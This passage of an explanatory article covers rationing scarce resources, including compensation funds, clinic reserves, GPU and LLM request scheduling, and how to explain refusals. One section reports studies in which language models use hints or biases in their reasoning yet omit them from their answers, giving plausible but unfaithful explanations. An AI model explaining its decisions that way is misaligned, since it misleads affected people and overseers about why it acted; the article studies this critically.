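| Projected proportional allocation | 0.782 | 0.776 | 0.778 |
| Best fixed fill rate | 0.544 | 0.469 | 0.544 |
| Optimisation using all the probabilities | 0.785 | 0.783 | 0.744 |
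| Hindsight benchmark | 0.831 | 0.831 | 0.831 |

With an accurate forecast, the best fixed fill rate was 100%, meaning first come, first served. When the forecast was too high, the allocator cut that rate to 49% and left 22% of the supplies unused while towns still needed them. Projected proportional allocation wasted at most about 1%. It also came close to the full optimisation. The full optimisation took a million simulated epidemics to calculate, and it gave the early towns too much when the forecast was too low.

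These results favour the simple rule, but the tests were easier than a real epidemic, which can differ from every model the allocator has. In the tests, the allocator knew which model generated the epidemics, apart from one deliberately wrong setting at a time. Even with a wrong setting, the rule could correct its forecast as each town's need became known.

### The cuts to September 11th awards

The September 11th Victim Compensation Fund (VCF) compensates people made ill by the attacks and their aftermath, including by toxic dust. Congress had given it $7.375 billion and set a filing deadline of December 2020. The fund calculated each claimant's losses and, until February 2019, did not reduce awards to leave money for later claims. This was in effect a fixed fill rate of 100%.

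That seemed affordable in early 2018, when the fund forecast 39,303 claims and total spending of $7.3 billion. The forecast assumed that new claims would level off. Instead, claims rose by 41% that year, and more of them were for people who had died. By February 2019 the fund expected up to 58,897 claims and $11.9 billion in spending, according to the VCF's *Seventh Annual Status Report* (2019).

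In October 2018 the fund warned that money might run short and asked the public how to divide what was left. This set off a rush of 8,108 new claims over the next four months, compared with the 2,912 the fund would have expected from the earlier monthly average. The fund's head, Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya, had said that any cuts would spare claims already filed. The rush made that impossible, and she apologised for "making a promise that I could not keep".

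For decisions from 25 February 2019, the fund cut calculated losses by 50% for claimants who had filed by 1 February and by 70% for those who filed later. Claimants with a terminal illness or severe financial hardship faced the 50% cut regardless of when they filed. The VCF's *Notice Of Inquiry And Determination Of Funding Insufficiency* confirms that the cuts applied to every undecided claim, so people who had filed early but waited a long time for a decision also lost money.

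Payments could fall by more than these percentages, because the fund still deducted other benefits in full. A claimant with losses of $300,000 who had received $60,000 in other benefits would have got $240,000 before the cuts, $90,000 after a 50% cut and $30,000 after a 70% cut.

Judging by the fund's own figures, projected proportional allocation would probably not have prevented this. Under the 2018 forecast, the fund had just enough money to pay everyone in full, so the rule would have set full payments. If the fund had known the higher 2019 forecast from the start, it could have paid everyone about 61%. But by February 2019 it had already awarded about $5 billion, and the rule would have given the remaining claimants roughly 33% to 43%, depending on the forecast. As with the Manville payment cuts, later claimants received less because an earlier forecast had been too low.

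Congress then ended the shortage with *Never Forget the Heroes* (U.S. Congress, 2019), which became law on 29 July, extended the filing deadline to 2090 and provided whatever money approved claims require. That September, Bhattacharyya (2019) reported in *Message from Special Master Rupa Bhattacharyya* that the fund had restored $193.7 million to nearly 1,700 people whose awards it had cut. Few allocators can count on getting extra money to reverse their cuts.

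### When half a grant is useless

A researcher who gets two-thirds of the price of a microscope cannot buy it. If all three projects in the grant example need at least 80% of their budgets to go ahead, fill rates of two-thirds would waste the entire 100.

In May 2026, Averbakh and colleagues proved that rules which meet each request in full or not at all cannot be as fair as rules that may meet part of a request. Suppose four hospitals each need 51 of 100 ventilators. An all-or-nothing rule can serve only one, so its fairest option is a lottery that gives each hospital a one-in-four chance. Their rule for whole units, which can meet part of a request, guarantees each hospital an average of at least 33% of its need. Because the needs are known in this example, the allocator could give each hospital 25 ventilators, or 49% of its need.

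Their rule handles uncertain need by randomly refusing some early requests. If expected need is *R* times supply, it accepts the first request with probability 1/(1 + *R*), then meets as much of each accepted request as the stock allows. It accepts later requests more readily to make up for the risk that the stock has run low, so the expected fraction of need met is 1/(1 + *R*) for every request. When *R* is 1.5, that fraction is 40%, the most any rule can guarantee by their measure if arrival patterns may change over time. If the pattern is steady, a different rule guarantees at least 52%.

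The proof assumes that every unit is useful, so it does not solve the problem with the microscope. The assumption is reasonable for ventilators, since a hospital with 25 can treat 25 patients. A funder whose grants don't work that way can ask each applicant for the smallest amount that would make the project worthwhile. If each minimum is 80% of the request, the three minimums are 48, 48 and 24. The fund can support any two of the projects but not all three, so the funder has to choose which to support. A protection level or a lottery suits that choice better than equal fractions.

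### Paying in stages or in rounds

A fund can also start with low payments and top them up later, as the J.T. Thorpe asbestos trust did. In the example where the third applicant needs either nothing or 60, the fund could first pay the other two 33.3 each. If the third applicant needs 60, she gets the remaining 33.3. If she needs nothing, the fund splits that money between the first two, bringing each to 50. Either way, everyone gets the same fill rate as under the hindsight benchmark. This works if the fund knows the highest possible total need and the first payment is useful on its own, for instance because it covers a pilot study.

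Manshadi and colleagues exclude later payments from their model because equipment that arrives after an epidemic's peak may be worth little. Later payments also take administrative effort. Draft laws in October 2018 would have required the VCF to pay the rest of any reduced award once money became available, and Bhattacharyya counted this requirement among the practical difficulties when she designed the cuts.

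Separate funding rounds remove the uncertainty within each round. As with a lottery held after a deadline, the order of requests no longer matters, and the fund can give everyone the same fraction. It still has to divide its money between rounds, which it can do by treating each round as a single claimant. If spring applicants need 120 and the fund expects autumn applicants to need 30, the rule gives the spring round 80 and keeps 20 for the autumn, a fill rate of two-thirds for both. Giving each round a fixed budget of 50 would protect autumn applicants from high spring demand, but here it would meet only 42% of the spring need and leave 20 unspent in the autumn.

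### Applicants who overstate their need

Proportional rules reward exaggeration. If the first applicant in the original example needs 60 but asks for 90, she gets 100 × 90 ÷ 180 = 50 instead of 40. If everyone inflates their requests by half and the fund raises its forecasts to match, the awards return to 40, 40 and 20. But if the first applicant then asked for only the 60 she needs, she would get 31.

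Manshadi and colleagues assume that claimants cannot misstate their need or choose when to ask. They defend this assumption for disasters, where officials can verify need and the law punishes false claims severely. The defence is weaker for research grants, because an applicant's budget is partly her own estimate. A funder can reduce the problem by calculating need from evidence that applicants do not control. The VCF, for example, calculated lost income from a claimant's earnings and degree of disability. That limited what people could gain by asking for more, but it did not stop them from rushing to ask before the money ran out.

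## Lending out the reserve and releasing it

The 20-slot clinic holds back six slots for urgent patients, and on an average day about 1.5 of them stay empty. An allocator can cut this waste in three ways. It can spread the reserve, leaving a little slack in many places instead of setting whole units aside. It can release the reserve on a schedule, as the number of late claimants still to come falls. Or it can lend reserved units to present claimants, on the condition that it can take them back if a late claimant needs them.

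The best method depends mainly on how soon the allocator can take a unit back. A scheduler can reclaim a GPU within seconds or minutes, so lending suits machines. A clinic cannot take back an appointment once the patient is in the room, so it should release slots. Spreading works where nobody can interrupt a user but many users finish at different times, as in a row of operating theatres. Money does not expire, so a grant fund needs these methods less. It can keep its reserve in short-term government bonds, which earn interest and turn back into cash. If its budget lapses at year end, it needs a release date early enough for applicants to spend the money.

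### Releasing slots at noon

Suppose all six reserved slots are in the afternoon, and three of the five urgent patients on an average day call before noon and two after. At noon the clinic can apply Littlewood's rule again, expecting two calls instead of five.

| Reserved slots still free | Chance that an afternoon caller uses the last of them | Expected value of keeping it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.865 | 3.46 |
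| 2 | 0.594 | 2.38 |
| 3 | 0.323 | 1.29 |
| 4 | 0.143 | 0.57 |

A routine visit is worth 1, so the clinic should now protect three slots and open any others to routine patients. If only one urgent patient has called by noon, five reserved slots are left and the clinic releases two. If three or more have called, it releases none. This policy reduces empty slots from 1.5 to 0.9 a day and raises the average score from 32.0 to 32.4, but the clinic turns away one additional urgent patient about every 14 days.

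If a busy morning suggests an outbreak, the clinic should keep more slots than this. The calculation also assumes that a routine patient can always take a released slot. If only half of the slots released at noon were filled, each would be worth 0.5 on average, and the clinic should keep a fourth slot because keeping it has an expected value of 0.57. Releasing slots later improves the forecast but leaves fewer people able to come. A list of routine patients who can come at short notice would help fill released slots. The clinic could then also start the day with a larger reserve, since unneeded slots would rarely go to waste.

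### Reserved tests that nobody used

Reserved time can go unused when it is released too late or not at all, as happened at a laboratory in Calgary. *Using Operational Analysis to Improve Access to Pulmonary Function Testing* (Ip, Asamoah-Barnieh and colleagues, 2016) studied 189 days of lung tests at a large teaching hospital. Four specialist clinics had reserved testing times, and the laboratory typically did not release the times they left unused. At a representative clinic, patients used only 41% of the reserved time. On 73% of days the specialist clinics needed less than their reserve, leaving between 15 minutes and seven hours of testing time empty.

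Other doctors could not book those times and thought the laboratory was short of capacity. Some sent patients to independent laboratories, although this one was only 64% full on average. On a quarter of days, staff booked specialist patients into general slots while reserved ones were still open, sometimes to bring the test closer to the patient's clinic appointment.

After seeing these figures, the hospital abolished the reserved times. Ip and colleagues conclude that access improves when all patients can use the same slots. Abolishing the reserve was reasonable because the laboratory had so much spare time. On the seven days when specialist demand exceeded the reserve, the general schedule had room for the extra patients. A laboratory that general patients filled weeks ahead would not have that room, so releasing unused reserved times a few days in advance would be safer than abolishing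 them. One small specialist clinic with steady weekly demand did use its reserved times well.

### One emergency theatre or slack in twelve

Hospitals can reserve a whole operating theatre for emergencies or leave some free time in every theatre. In 2007, researchers simulated both designs for Erasmus MC, a teaching hospital in Rotterdam with 12 theatres and about five emergency operations a day. Spreading the reserve over all 12 theatres cut the average emergency wait from 74 minutes to 8 and reduced overtime by 20%.

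If an emergency theatre is in use, the next emergency patient has to wait for that one operation to end. With 12 theatres in use, the wait is shorter because the patient can take whichever comes free first. If each theatre were at a random point in a two-hour operation, the first would come free after about nine minutes on average. The patients with planned operations in that theatre would then have to wait or move.

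The hospital closed its emergency theatre because of these results, but later evidence from real hospitals was less favourable. *Dedicated operating room for emergency surgery generates more utilization, less overtime* (van Veen-Berkx, Elkhuizen and colleagues, 2015) analysed 467,522 operations at three university medical centres. After one centre closed its emergency theatre, its overtime rose, contrary to the simulation, and its use of theatre time increased slightly. The two centres that kept theirs had a larger increase in theatre use and a fall in overtime. They also cancelled a smaller share of operations because of emergencies.

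A simulation can put the same patients through both designs, so any difference must come from the design. But this one assumed that staff were always available, that every theatre could handle every operation and that each department kept its share of time free. As the researchers warned, a department can gain by filling its free time with planned operations and relying on the others' slack. The reserve disappears if several departments do this.

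The later study recorded what staff actually did. However, only one of the three hospitals closed its emergency theatre, so other changes there could explain part of the result, regardless of how many operations the data include. The study also compared theatre use, overtime and cancellations, so it does not refute the prediction that emergency waits would fall. A hospital could reasonably spread its reserve to shorten those waits, but it should not count on less overtime, and it would need to stop departments from booking operations into the time kept free.

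### How GFS decides what to lend

GFS, the scheduler for Alibaba's GPU clusters, lends spare GPUs to low-priority jobs and can take those GPUs back for high-priority jobs. Duan and colleagues describe a five-step calculation.

1. The forecaster separates each organisation's past GPU use into a slow trend and repeating cycles. It adds the hour, the weekday, holidays and details such as the type of GPU, then predicts a mean and a standard deviation for each coming hour. This lets it learn, for instance, that one organisation's demand falls by 35.7% at weekends.
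2. From each forecast, GFS takes a high estimate that demand should stay below with a chosen probability, set at 90% in the tests. It finds each organisation's peak over the next few hours and adds the peaks together.
3. It subtracts this total from the cluster's capacity. The rest is available for lending.
4. It multiplies that amount by a safety factor, which starts at 1. The result cannot exceed the GPUs that are idle now plus those already on loan for the whole period.
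5. It lowers the safety factor if low-priority jobs have recently suffered too many evictions, and raises it if evictions are rare but jobs are waiting a long time.

Suppose a cluster has 1,000 GPUs and four organisations, each expected to need 150, with a standard deviation of 25. The 90% estimate is 182 for each, or 728 in total, so GFS can lend the other 272. If the organisations' needs are independent, 728 is cautious, because total demand would exceed 664 only one time in ten. If they all face the same deadline and their demand rises together, 728 is the right figure.

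High-priority jobs can reclaim lent GPUs anyway, so the forecast mainly protects the borrowers. Duan and colleagues tested this in a simulation by replacing the forecaster with a cruder rule based on each organisation's peak in the previous week. High-priority jobs still waited less than half a minute on average. But the average wait for low-priority jobs rose from about 10 minutes to nearly three hours, and their eviction rate rose from 1.2% to 8.1%.

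A longer guarantee to borrowers also means fewer loans. When the researchers extended the guaranteed period from one hour to four, the average wait for low-priority jobs rose from 10 minutes to 52, while the eviction rate hardly changed.

### Two formulas that need correcting

Equation 9 in the GFS paper has an error that would affect anyone programming the method from the printed formulas. It gives the lendable amount as capacity minus the *larger* of capacity and forecast demand, which can never be positive. In the example, the result is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The equation should subtract the *smaller* of the two, which gives 1,000 − 728 = 272. This also fits the paper's text, which sets the amount to zero when demand exceeds capacity.

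Equation 11, which adjusts the safety factor, appears to use *p* for two different things. Elsewhere *p* is the guarantee rate, set at 0.9. With that value, Equation 11 would lower the safety factor only when the eviction rate exceeded 1.5*p*, or 135%. No eviction rate can be that high, so the scheduler would never cut its lending, and it would treat an eviction rate of 40% as low.

The equation makes sense if *p* here means the tolerated eviction rate, 1 − 0.9 = 10%. GFS would then lower the safety factor when the eviction rate exceeded 15%. It would raise the factor when the rate was below 5% and the longest wait was over an hour. At an eviction rate of 20%, the factor would halve, cutting the example's 272 GPUs to 136. At 2%, with a long queue, it would rise by 30%, allowing up to 354 GPUs if enough were free. The simulated scheduler did lend GPUs successfully, so these are probably errors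 in the printed formulas rather than in the software.

### How much GFS improved

Duan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a cluster of 10,365 GPUs where, on average, 49.5% of low-priority runs ended in eviction. The rate peaked at 93.5% in the late morning and fell to 2.3% at quiet times. They date these figures to October 2024. But when they compare the production cluster before and after GFS, they use January 2024 as "before" and October 2024 as "after", and report eviction rates below 10% in October. The two accounts conflict, so 49.5% is not a safe baseline for measuring what GFS achieved. The comparison also has no control group, and the jobs people submitted may have changed between January and October.

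The paper's introduction presents the cuts of 33.0% in evictions and 44.1% in queueing as production results, but they match the averages from its simulations. Those simulations compared GFS with the best rival scheduler on each measure under light, medium and heavy low-priority demand. The rivals were already good at avoiding evictions. Under medium demand, the best rival's eviction rate was 1.78%, against 1.21% for GFS. The difference in waiting was more noticeable, with about 20 minutes for the best rival and 10 for GFS.

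### Holding back requests to a language model

Companies that run LLMs for many users make similar decisions every second. An LLM writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the software stores intermediate results for every token in GPU memory, so a request needs more memory as its answer grows. Nobody knows in advance how long the answer will be. If the memory fills up, the software has to evict a request and later reload or recompute its stored results.

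The widely used serving program vLLM normally admits requests in order of arrival, according to *Position* (2026). A stronger principle is *work conservation*, never leaving capacity idle while a request is waiting. *Throughput-Optimal Scheduling Algorithms for LLM Inference and AI Agents* (2025) proves that work-conserving rules achieve the highest possible throughput on a single server. This result does not settle whether to keep a reserve, because throughput measures only the total amount of work done, not whose requests had to wait. It also does not extend to AI agents that pass tasks around a loop of servers, where the system can become unstable even though no server idles unnecessarily.

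Other rules deliberately delay requests. Dong and Cao (2026), in *Flow-Controlled Scheduling for LLM Inference with Provable Stability Guarantees*, limit how many can start at each step. A request with a 10-token prompt and a 60-token answer uses 11 units of memory at first and 70 at the end. If the software admits as many requests as fit now, they may later need more memory than there is, and evicting them wastes the work already done.

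In Dong and Cao's first simulation, their rule gave higher throughput and shorter delays than the alternatives. Arriving requests needed about 20,300 units of memory per step and only 16,492 were available, so the queue would have grown under any rule. The advantage narrowed with prompts from real conversations, and the researchers expect that admitting requests greedily may work better in light traffic. Their rule holds memory for requests already running as their answers grow, but it does not protect people who have yet to ask.

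*ProServe* (Huang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) leaves room for later requests. Suppose a short request arrives when one machine is moderately busy and another is lightly loaded. Ordinary load balancing sends it to the second machine, and then neither may have enough room for a long request that follows. ProServe sends the short request to the busier machine if it can still meet its deadline there, which keeps more of the other machine free. To avoid waste, it gives work to a nearly idle machine first. Across several datasets, the whole system scored up to 35% higher than the systems it was compared with, on a measure that gives more weight to timely service for high-priority clients. Giving each priority class its own machines did much worse than sharing, because some machines could be overloaded while others stood idle.

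Bali, Ponnapalli and colleagues (2026), in *Token Latency Fairness*, show how to decide what to keep idle and what to lend. In their system, each client has a fair share of memory for stored results, which speed up the client's next request. The software reserves only the part that it could not restore within an allowed delay:

reserve = fair share − amount restorable in time,

or zero if that is negative. In one test with four clients, each client's fair share was about 82,000 tokens. With a total allowed delay of one second, the reserve was about 69,000 tokens. With five seconds, of which four were for restoring memory, it was about 20,000, and other clients could borrow the rest.

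Bali and colleagues then simulated seven ordinary clients, using records of real ChatGPT conversations, and one client that flooded the system with requests. With fixed memory shares, 99% of the ordinary clients' requests received their first token within 0.83 seconds. Lending with an allowed delay of five seconds raised that time only to 1.36 seconds and gave the heavy client 8.6 times as much output. Without any such protection, the ordinary clients' time was 512 seconds. The guarantee holds only if requests arrive below a certain rate, so a company would still need to limit heavy use.

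The principle also applies outside computing. An allocator can lend whatever it can get back before a late claimant would suffer from the delay.

### What borrowers are owed

Preemption shifts the risk from absent claimants to borrowers, who may lose time and work when a loan ends. In *Queuing for Inference*, Ni and Tripathi (2026) model this for LLM requests, where restoring an interrupted request takes more work the further it had progressed. A rule that minimises average delay when interruptions add no work can then waste much of the system's capacity. They propose prioritising short jobs but limiting how often the scheduler can interrupt others.

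If somebody has to lose a unit, the least harmful choice is often the request that has made the least progress. Dong and Cao therefore evict the newest request first. GFS instead estimates the work each job would lose by multiplying its number of GPUs by the time since it last saved. An eight-GPU job that last saved 45 minutes ago would lose six GPU-hours, while a one-GPU job that last saved two hours ago would lose two, so GFS tries to spare the first. Its choice of machine also depends on how many jobs it would have to evict. When Duan and colleagues made the choice random in their simulation, the eviction rate rose from 1.2% to 3.0%.

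Frequent saving makes lending much less harmful. Suppose a job saves its work every hour, and saving and restarting take no time. The job wastes about 5% of its running time if evictions come at random about once every ten hours, and 42% if they come about once an hour. Warning a job before eviction helps little unless the job has time to save. A 30-second warning prevents nearly all the loss for a job that can save in ten seconds, but does little for one that needs two minutes. The warning should last as long as a save takes, or the system should save work continuously. ProServe saves continuously, and copies low-priority requests' stored results more often because those requests are more likely to be evicted.

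Borrowers also need protection from repeated evictions and long waits. ProServe can move a request to the front of the queue once it has waited longer than a set limit. GFS can stop sending low-priority jobs to machines with many recent evictions. Without such protections, a policy of evicting the job that has made the least progress could repeatedly force the same job to start over.

Delays can fall heavily on one group even without preemption. *Scheduling the Unschedulable* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) simulated a company that could reorder its requests to an outside LLM provider but not interrupt them. It compared two policies with first come, first served, using the delay that 90% of requests stayed within. Favouring short requests cut their delay by 27% but raised the delay for long requests by 116%. Alternating between the two groups cut the delay for short requests by 32% and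 raised it for long ones by only 17%. Alternating was better for both groups than favouring short requests, so a large delay for one group does not prove that the delay was needed to help another.

Cloud customers who accept preemptible GPUs get a large discount. Duan and colleagues add that the provider cannot charge for a job that it evicts before the guaranteed period ends. These terms are fair if customers know them in advance, as with published usage limits, and could have paid for a machine that can't be preempted. A researcher whose employer assigns her to the low-priority queue has not agreed to such terms, so she has a stronger claim to enough warning to save her work and to priority when the next machine comes free.

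## Explaining a refusal while capacity stands free

At nine in the morning, a routine patient asks the 20-slot clinic for an appointment. Other routine patients have already taken 14 slots, and the clinic is holding the last six for urgent callers, so it refuses her. The reason is less obvious to her than it would be on a full day, because she can see that three o'clock is empty, and even the clinic doesn't yet know who the slot is for.

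She may suspect that nobody will come. She would usually be right about the last of the six slots, because six or more urgent patients call on only 38% of days. The clinic holds that slot anyway because it counts an urgent visit as worth four routine ones. Telling her that someone else needs the slot would therefore be misleading, but the clinic can truthfully say that someone might need it and how likely that is.

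### What to tell the patient

An adequate explanation covers six points:

- the rule that led to the refusal;
- the forecast behind the rule;
- the class in which the clinic has put the patient, and why;
- what would have changed the result;
- when the clinic opens unused slots to everyone;
- how to appeal.

For the patient at nine o'clock, it could read:

> We can't offer you an appointment at the moment. Six of today's 20 slots are still free, but we are keeping them for people with urgent problems. About five such people call on an average day, and six or more call on nearly four days in ten. We have treated your request as routine because you asked for a medication review and reported no new symptoms. A nurse will reassess your request if you tell us now about any new or worsening symptoms. At noon we open any slots that we no longer expect to need, which happens on about four days in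 ten, and you can join the list for one. We can also see you on Thursday at 10:20. If you think we have made a mistake, you can call reception and a member of staff will review the decision this morning.

The noon figure follows from the clinic's release rule, since no more than two urgent patients call before noon on 42% of days.

A vague version would read, "Due to high demand, no appointments are available today. Please try again later." This is untrue, since six appointments are available to somebody. It also doesn't help her decide whether to wait until noon, correct the clinic's view of her symptoms or come on Thursday. If she tries again every hour, she ties up a phone line that urgent patients need.

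Whoever reviews an appeal should check that the clinic put the patient in the right class and followed its own rule. If an appeal could succeed just because a slot was still free, the reserved slots would go to patients who complain instead of those who call in the afternoon, who would not be there to object.

### When a true explanation misleads

A statement of what would have changed the result can be true but tell the patient very little. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proves that such a statement gives no reliable information about how a system behaves unless it holds across a range of similar cases. The paper recommends telling people what that range is. In its example, a credit applicant learns that higher savings would have led to approval, but only if the increase was large enough and the applicant didn't open a checking account.

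At the clinic, "You would have got a slot if you had called at 8:40" may be true today but false tomorrow if the routine slots run out at 8:15. "The first 14 routine patients each day get a slot" is true on any day when the clinic protects six slots.

A list of factors can mislead too. A popular method called SHAP divides a system's output into contributions from each fact about a case. The *Explanation Cards* paper warns that these contributions don't generally show what would happen if one fact changed, because the effect of one fact can depend on the others. Under the clinic's rule, for example, a routine patient gets an appointment when seven slots are left, just as an urgent one does, but is refused for being routine when six are left. Stating the rule is clearer than giving "routine" a weight.

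### Federal medical supplies in 2020

When American states asked FEMA for medical equipment in spring 2020, the agency was trying to meet their current needs while keeping part of the stockpile for later ones. Manshadi and colleagues describe its decisions as inconsistent and not transparent. "We don't know how the federal government is making those decisions," said Casey Katims, Washington state's federal liaison.

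A state that gets 40% of its request and no explanation cannot tell whether the agency kept the rest for later outbreaks, sent it to a state in greater need, or made a mistake. The state therefore doesn't know what evidence might change the decision.

Manshadi and colleagues count transparency among the advantages of projected proportional allocation. Under this rule, the grant fund in the earlier example could tell its first applicant, "You need 60, we have 100, and we expect later applicants to need 90, so you get 100 × 60 ÷ 150 = 40." She can check the arithmetic and dispute the estimate of 90. A decision reached by optimising over every possible course of events can't be explained in a sentence like this.

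### Claude's peak-hour limits

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, limits how much each user can do in a five-hour session. On 26 March 2026, its engineer Thariq Shihipar announced on X that users would reach this limit faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The change applied to free, Pro and Max plans and did not affect weekly limits. Its stated purpose was "to manage growing demand for Claude", which does not necessarily mean holding capacity for users who had not yet logged on. Shihipar said that about 7% of users would hit limits they would not have hit before, according to TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026). He advised people to move heavy background jobs to other hours.

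A user whose session ran out at eight in the morning was in a similar position to the clinic's patient, because the service was still running for other people. The posts listed the hours and plans affected by the change and ways to avoid the worst of it. But the passages TechRadar quotes don't include the forecast behind the change, how much faster sessions would run down, or when the change would end.

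Anthropic also handled the announcement poorly. The explanation came after days of unanswered complaints, according to PiunikaWeb (2026). A screenshot in The Letter Two's *Anthropic's Demand Problem Is a Good Problem—Until It Isn't* (2026) shows that Anthropic posted about the change on Reddit too, but TechRadar thought many users might never hear of it. Earlier that month, the company had used Claude's official X account to announce a temporary doubling of off-peak limits.

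Anthropic later reversed part of the change, removing the peak-hour reduction for Claude Code, its programming tool, on Pro and Max accounts. In the announcement, *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX*, the company credited new computing capacity for the higher limits it announced at the same time. The announcement did not mention free accounts or peak-hour limits on other uses of Claude.

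Both cases show that people resent rationing they cannot understand. Neither case had a comparison group that received a better explanation, so we can't tell how many people would have accepted the rationing if it had been explained better.

### Plausible reasons that are not the real ones

An LLM can write a fluent explanation that has little to do with its decision. Researchers call an explanation *faithful* if it accurately reflects the factors behind the decision. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes leaving out a factor that mattered from citing one that did not. Suppose an LLM refuses a patient because her message is full of spelling mistakes, then tells her that her symptoms are mild. She will waste her appeal arguing about her symptoms because nobody will know that her spelling caused the refusal.

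*Lie to Me* (2026) tested whether models acknowledge hints placed in the questions they answer. Three of the models usually mentioned the hint in their working, the text a model writes before its answer, but hardly ever in the answer. GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in its working in 93.0% of cases and in its answers in none, while DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale did so in 97.8% and 5.3%. These figures are approximate because they rely on keywords, but the gap is very large. If an allocator shows patients only its answer, they will miss information that appears only in its working.

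The same study found that models were less open about hints that exerted social pressure than about hints that involved breaking rules. An allocator in a clinic will often face social pressure, for example when a caller mentions that she knows the practice manager.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found models justifying biased answers to naturally worded questions without disclosing the bias. Models that reason at length before answering generally did better, but they still sometimes did this. *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Turpin and colleagues in which models often rationalised answers based on stereotypes about a person's group without mentioning the stereotype.

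Other researchers are more positive about such explanations. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a model's reasoning can be faithful even if it doesn't mention a hint. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that models' explanations help predict how the models will behave in other cases, although some are highly misleading. In one example, a model had to choose between letting four men die by doing nothing and causing four women to die by acting. It did nothing, and explained that it avoids active measures when the numbers are equal. Swapping the men and the women is one way to check this explanation. If the model then acts, its principle did not decide the first case.

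Explanations that are informative on average may be good enough for a researcher studying a model, but a refused patient needs the real reason in her own case.

### Writing the explanation from the log

A safer method is to record what determined the decision and build the explanation from that record. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a faithful explanation must be written separately from the decision, because asking a model to explain itself may change what it decides. The clinic could do this in four steps.

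1. Before deciding, the software logs the time, the slots left, the protection level, the forecast, the patient's class and the facts that put her in it.
2. Ordinary code applies the rule to those values. With six slots left, a protection level of six and a routine patient, it refuses.
3. The code changes one value at a time and runs the rule again. This shows that she would have got a slot if there had been seven left, or if her problem had been urgent.
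4. A template turns the logged values and these results into a message.

An LLM can then translate or simplify the message, as long as another program checks that the numbers, the class and the times are unchanged.

The weak point is the patient's class. If an LLM reads her message and labels it "routine", the log contains the label but not what led to it. The clinic could avoid this by asking fixed questions about symptoms and using a written rule to assign a class from the answers. The log would then contain the reason for the class, though fixed questions may miss an unusual emergency.

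If the clinic uses an LLM for this step, it can test the model by changing one detail. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives the example of a model judging the sentence "Jordan stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report". If inserting the word "secretly" changes the model's judgement, a faithful explanation should mention the secrecy. The clinic could likewise add spelling mistakes to a patient's message and see whether her class changes. It should run each version several times, because an LLM can give different answers to identical messages.

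### The right to an explanation in European law

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a person can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" when software alone makes a decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Scholars long debated whether this created a right to an explanation of an individual decision, as *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) recounts. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that it does.

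The case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had found her not creditworthy. When she asked for an explanation, the company told her it had given certain data about her equal weight, and it sent her a score that indicated very good credit. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that this information was wrong. So conventional software can also come with an explanation that contradicts its decision.

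The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, in a concise and intelligible form. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step is not enough. Telling the person how far different personal data would have changed the result may be sufficient. If the company believes the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see.

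The words "actually applied" seem to rule out a plausible reason that an LLM makes up afterwards. The ruling is less clear about reserves, because it concerns how a company uses a person's own data. A patient's symptoms are her personal data, but the number of free slots and the forecast of urgent calls are not. The right also doesn't apply if an employee considers an AI system's recommendation and makes the decision, rather than just approving what the system recommends.

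Article 86 of the EU's AI Act can apply even when a person makes the final decision. It covers decisions based on the output of most of the high-risk AI systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, the organisation using the system must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The article applies only where EU law does not already provide a right to this explanation.

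Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027 but did not postpone Article 86. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* notes that the delayed rules include those that determine which systems count as high-risk. It is therefore unclear how much a claimant can do with Article 86 before December 2027. High-risk systems already in use by 2 December 2027 mostly stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

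Annex III includes systems used in employment, education and access to essential services. The table gives a plausible reading of how the two rights apply to allocators in the EU.

| | GDPR right to an explanation | Article 86 of the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Compute queue | Rarely, since a delayed job seldom affects a person as seriously as a legal decision would | Unlikely |
| Clinic slots | If software alone refuses care and the effect is serious; a few days' wait for a routine review may not qualify | Plausible, as access to an essential service |
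| Grant budget | If software alone rejects an individual; the right does not belong to organisations | Plausible for welfare payments, unlikely for most research grants |

### Patients who call themselves urgent

Publishing the rule gives routine patients a reason to describe their problems as urgent, because they learn that the clinic holds six slots for urgent problems. Suppose three routine patients do this every day, and all of them get slots before any urgent patient calls. The first takes a slot whose expected value to urgent patients is 1.54 and uses it for a visit worth 1, a loss of 0.54. The second causes a loss of 1.24 and the third a loss of 1.94, because each slot they take makes the remaining ones more valuable. Together they lower the clinic's average score from 32.0 to 28.3 and raise the number of urgent patients it turns away from about one every two days to more than two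 a day.

One false claim a day therefore does little harm, and the clinic need not question every caller. Widespread exaggeration is much worse, partly because it distorts the forecast. The clinic's records would show eight urgent requests a day instead of five. Under Littlewood's rule, the clinic would then protect ten slots, leaving only ten for people who admit that their problem is routine. More of them would miss out, and more would be tempted to exaggerate. To prevent this, doctors can record after each visit whether the problem was really urgent, and the clinic can base its forecast on those records.

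Disclosing the size of the reserve, the forecast and the noon release would give little help to a patient who wants to cheat, since she can already see the empty slots. The exact criteria for urgency would help her more, but keeping them secret harms honest patients who play down their symptoms, such as a man who mentions chest pain at the end of a request for a repeat prescription. A reasonable compromise is to publish the warning signs, have a nurse ask follow-up questions, and show the detailed scoring only to regulators and auditors. A patient who asks about her own refusal should still learn which of her answers decided it.

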